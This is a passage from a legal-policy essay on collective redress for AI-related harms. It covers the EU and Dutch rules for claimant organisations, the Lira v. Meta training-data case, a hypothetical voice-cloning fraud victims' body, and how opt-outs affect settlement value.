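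Since 1994, American bankruptcy law has allowed a reorganising asbestos company to transfer future claims to a trust, but only if the court appoints someone to represent the future claimants. An AI settlement could use the same arrangement, though the representative would have to estimate harms much less familiar than asbestos disease.

### European rules for claimant organisations

European law checks the organisation before the case goes far. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020) requires every member state to let approved organisations sue companies on behalf of consumers. To sue in another member state, an organisation must meet these conditions, among others:

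- It is non-profit and has publicly worked to protect consumers for at least 12 months.
- It is independent of companies and others with an economic interest in the case.
- It has procedures to prevent conflicts between its funders and consumers.
- It publishes its sources of funding, its management and its membership structure.

Member states may apply the same conditions to organisations that sue only in their own country. They can also approve an organisation for a single domestic case.

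A funder must not influence decisions, including decisions to settle, in ways that harm the consumers. It also may not pay for a case against its own competitor or against a company on which it depends. If a court has justified doubts, it can demand a list of funding sources, order changes, or refuse to let the organisation bring the case.

Courts must also review settlements, but the directive is weaker here because it requires them to check only whether the terms break mandatory national law or cannot be enforced. Each member state decides whether a judge may reject a settlement as unfair and whether consumers may refuse to be bound by it. In a country that allowed neither, a lawful but unfair settlement could bind every consumer in the case.

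The Netherlands has stricter rules, which also cover claims by people who are not consumers. *Five years of WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the country's 2020 collective action law. An organisation seeking damages needs non-profit directors, internal supervision, a way for the people it represents to take part in decisions, enough money to run the case, and sufficient control over it. A court may order the organisation to disclose its funding agreement, according to Global Legal Post's *The Netherlands*. Rival organisations have at least three months to bring their own claims, after which the court appoints one exclusive representative. The outcome binds Dutch residents unless they opt out, and generally binds people abroad only if they opt in.

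These checks are slow. Rijnhout and colleagues counted 95 actions by the end of April 2025, and none had produced a final judgment on collective damages. At least two had settled early, but lawyers and others who work on such cases said that long disputes over whether an organisation qualifies remove the incentive to settle.

Much of the argument is about how many victims must support the organisation. The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, claimed 10 billion euros from the software companies Oracle and Salesforce for collecting the data of ten million internet users. As evidence of support, it relied on "likes" on its website. Salesforce (2024) objected that the foundation existed only for this case and that a commercial funder would take 10 to 25 per cent, or up to 2.5 billion euros.

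An appeal court accepted this, but the Dutch Supreme Court overturned that decision on 17 July 2026. Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026) explains that the organisation must have the support of a sufficiently large share of the people the judgment would bind, though the court set no percentage. It helps if the registered supporters are a balanced reflection of the whole group. La Gro's *WAMCA Supreme Court ruling* (2026) adds that backing from other organisations can count. Another appeal court will now reconsider the foundation's case.

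That rule seems sensible, because a foundation with a few hundred supporters should not be able to give up the claims of ten million people, most of whom will never hear that they could have opted out.

### The Dutch writers' case against Meta

In December 2026, the copyright organisation Lira served a summons on Meta, starting a collective case on behalf of Dutch writers. IO+'s *Dutch authors and journalists sue Meta over AI training* (2026) reports that the Dutch unions for journalists and authors back the case. Lira alleges that Meta trained its models on pirated texts from collections such as Library Genesis, one of the two collections that Anthropic had used. It wants the court to declare this unlawful and to order Meta to stop using the texts and offering the models. Meta rejects the accusation as unfounded, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meta verwerpt beschuldiging Stichting Lira over AI-gebruik*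 (2026).

The reports mention no claim for damages, but the organisations hope that a ruling will lead to a collective payment scheme. *Schrijvers, journalisten en vertalers komen in opstand tegen big tech*, the campaign page of Lira, Auteursbond and NVJ, asks writers for statements of support, partly to show that Lira acts for a broad and representative group. The EU directive would not help these writers, because it protects only people acting outside their trade or profession.

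Like the Claims Conference's founders, Lira has the advantage of having existed before the dispute. It already licenses writers' work and collects and distributes the fees, so it would know how to pay many of the people it represents.

### A body for victims of AI-enabled fraud

Fraud victims have no organisation like Lira. Suppose criminals use a developer's voice-cloning tool to impersonate people's relatives and steal 89 million euros from 20,000 people in the Netherlands, with 2,000 losing 40,000 euros each and 18,000 losing 500 each. The victims do not know one another. Some are too ashamed to come forward, and others never learn that the voice was artificial. In 1952 the Claims Conference could find people in need through welfare agencies that already worked with them, but here only the banks and the police have the victims' names.

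A new foundation signs up 1,500 victims, 1,200 of whom lost 40,000 euros each. Nobody can say whether a Dutch court would consider 7.5 per cent of the victims enough. But people with large losses are clearly overrepresented, since they make up four-fifths of the supporters and only a tenth of all victims. They will probably want payments in proportion to losses, while many other victims would gain from a flat rate. The foundation could reserve board seats for people with small losses and seek the backing of consumer groups.

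The criminals may also have kept recordings and personal details to use later. Their future victims are in much the same position as the healthy workers in the asbestos cases, so somebody independent should negotiate for them, or the settlement should leave their claims intact.

An established consumer association would probably be the best founder. It has a public record and answers to its members, but it may not have enough money for years of litigation. A commercial funder has the money, but one that charges 20 per cent would take 4 million euros from a settlement of 20 million. Banks that have refunded customers might contribute, but they would want to recover those refunds from the same developer. The EU directive allows public funding, which seems preferable unless the government is to blame for failing to stop the fraud.

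The developer might offer to set up and fund the body. Such a body could not meet the directive's test of independence, and it would be unlikely to press the developer hard for money. If several groups of lawyers want to represent the victims, the developer can also settle with whichever group will accept least, a practice American lawyers call a reverse auction. The Dutch system, in which the court appoints one representative, makes this harder.

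Refusing the developer's money would still be a mistake. West Germany financed the Claims Conference's work, but the Conference had chosen its own leaders before the talks began. A developer could likewise pay a fixed sum that it cannot take back and let consumer groups and victims choose the board. That body could reasonably hand out emergency grants, but it should not release anyone's claims, because the developer would in effect be on both sides of the bargain. To get a release, the developer can ask each victim, who should have independent advice, or negotiate with a court-approved representative.

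### Finality and the freedom to sue

Developers pay partly for the harm and partly to end the dispute. Suppose the developer in the fraud case thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of losing in court and would spend 10 million euros on its defence. Its expected cost is 36.7 million euros (30 per cent of 89 million, plus 10 million), so it would pay up to that amount, or 41 per cent of the losses, to a body that can bind all the victims.

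Now suppose the body cannot bind anyone who refuses, and 500 people with large losses prefer to sue. Their claims total 20 million euros, and the developer still has a 30 per cent chance of having to pay them. Its defence might cost 8 million, because most of the work is the same for 500 claimants as for 20,000. It therefore holds back 14 million, 6 million for the expected payout and 8 million for the defence, and offers everyone else at most 22.7 million, which covers 33 per cent of their losses. Someone who lost 40,000 euros and stays in the settlement gets about 13,200 euros instead of 16,500.

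So the people who stay are worse off because others can leave. The freedom to leave still seems worth keeping, because the 500 may have much better evidence than the others, and a body that could lose its claimants has more reason to reject a poor offer. Developers can protect themselves with a clause that lets them withdraw from the settlement if too many victims opt out. Few victims may want to leave when the offer is good, as in the Anthropic settlement.

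This argument does not work for people who cannot yet know that they have been harmed, since they have no real chance to opt out. The payer also cannot be sure that a release covering them will last. In 2001 an American appeals court, relying on *Amchem* and *Ortiz*, let two Vietnam veterans sue over Agent Orange. Their cancers had appeared after the settlement fund closed, and the court found that nobody had adequately represented such people in the 1984 settlement. The chemical companies eventually won, but they had to go back to court over a dispute they had already paid to settle.

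A developer would do better to buy releases only from people who already know about their losses, and to set money aside for those who discover theirs later. It will pay less for the narrower release. The later victims would keep their right to sue, but they would need the reserve because the developer might be bankrupt by the time they discovered their losses.
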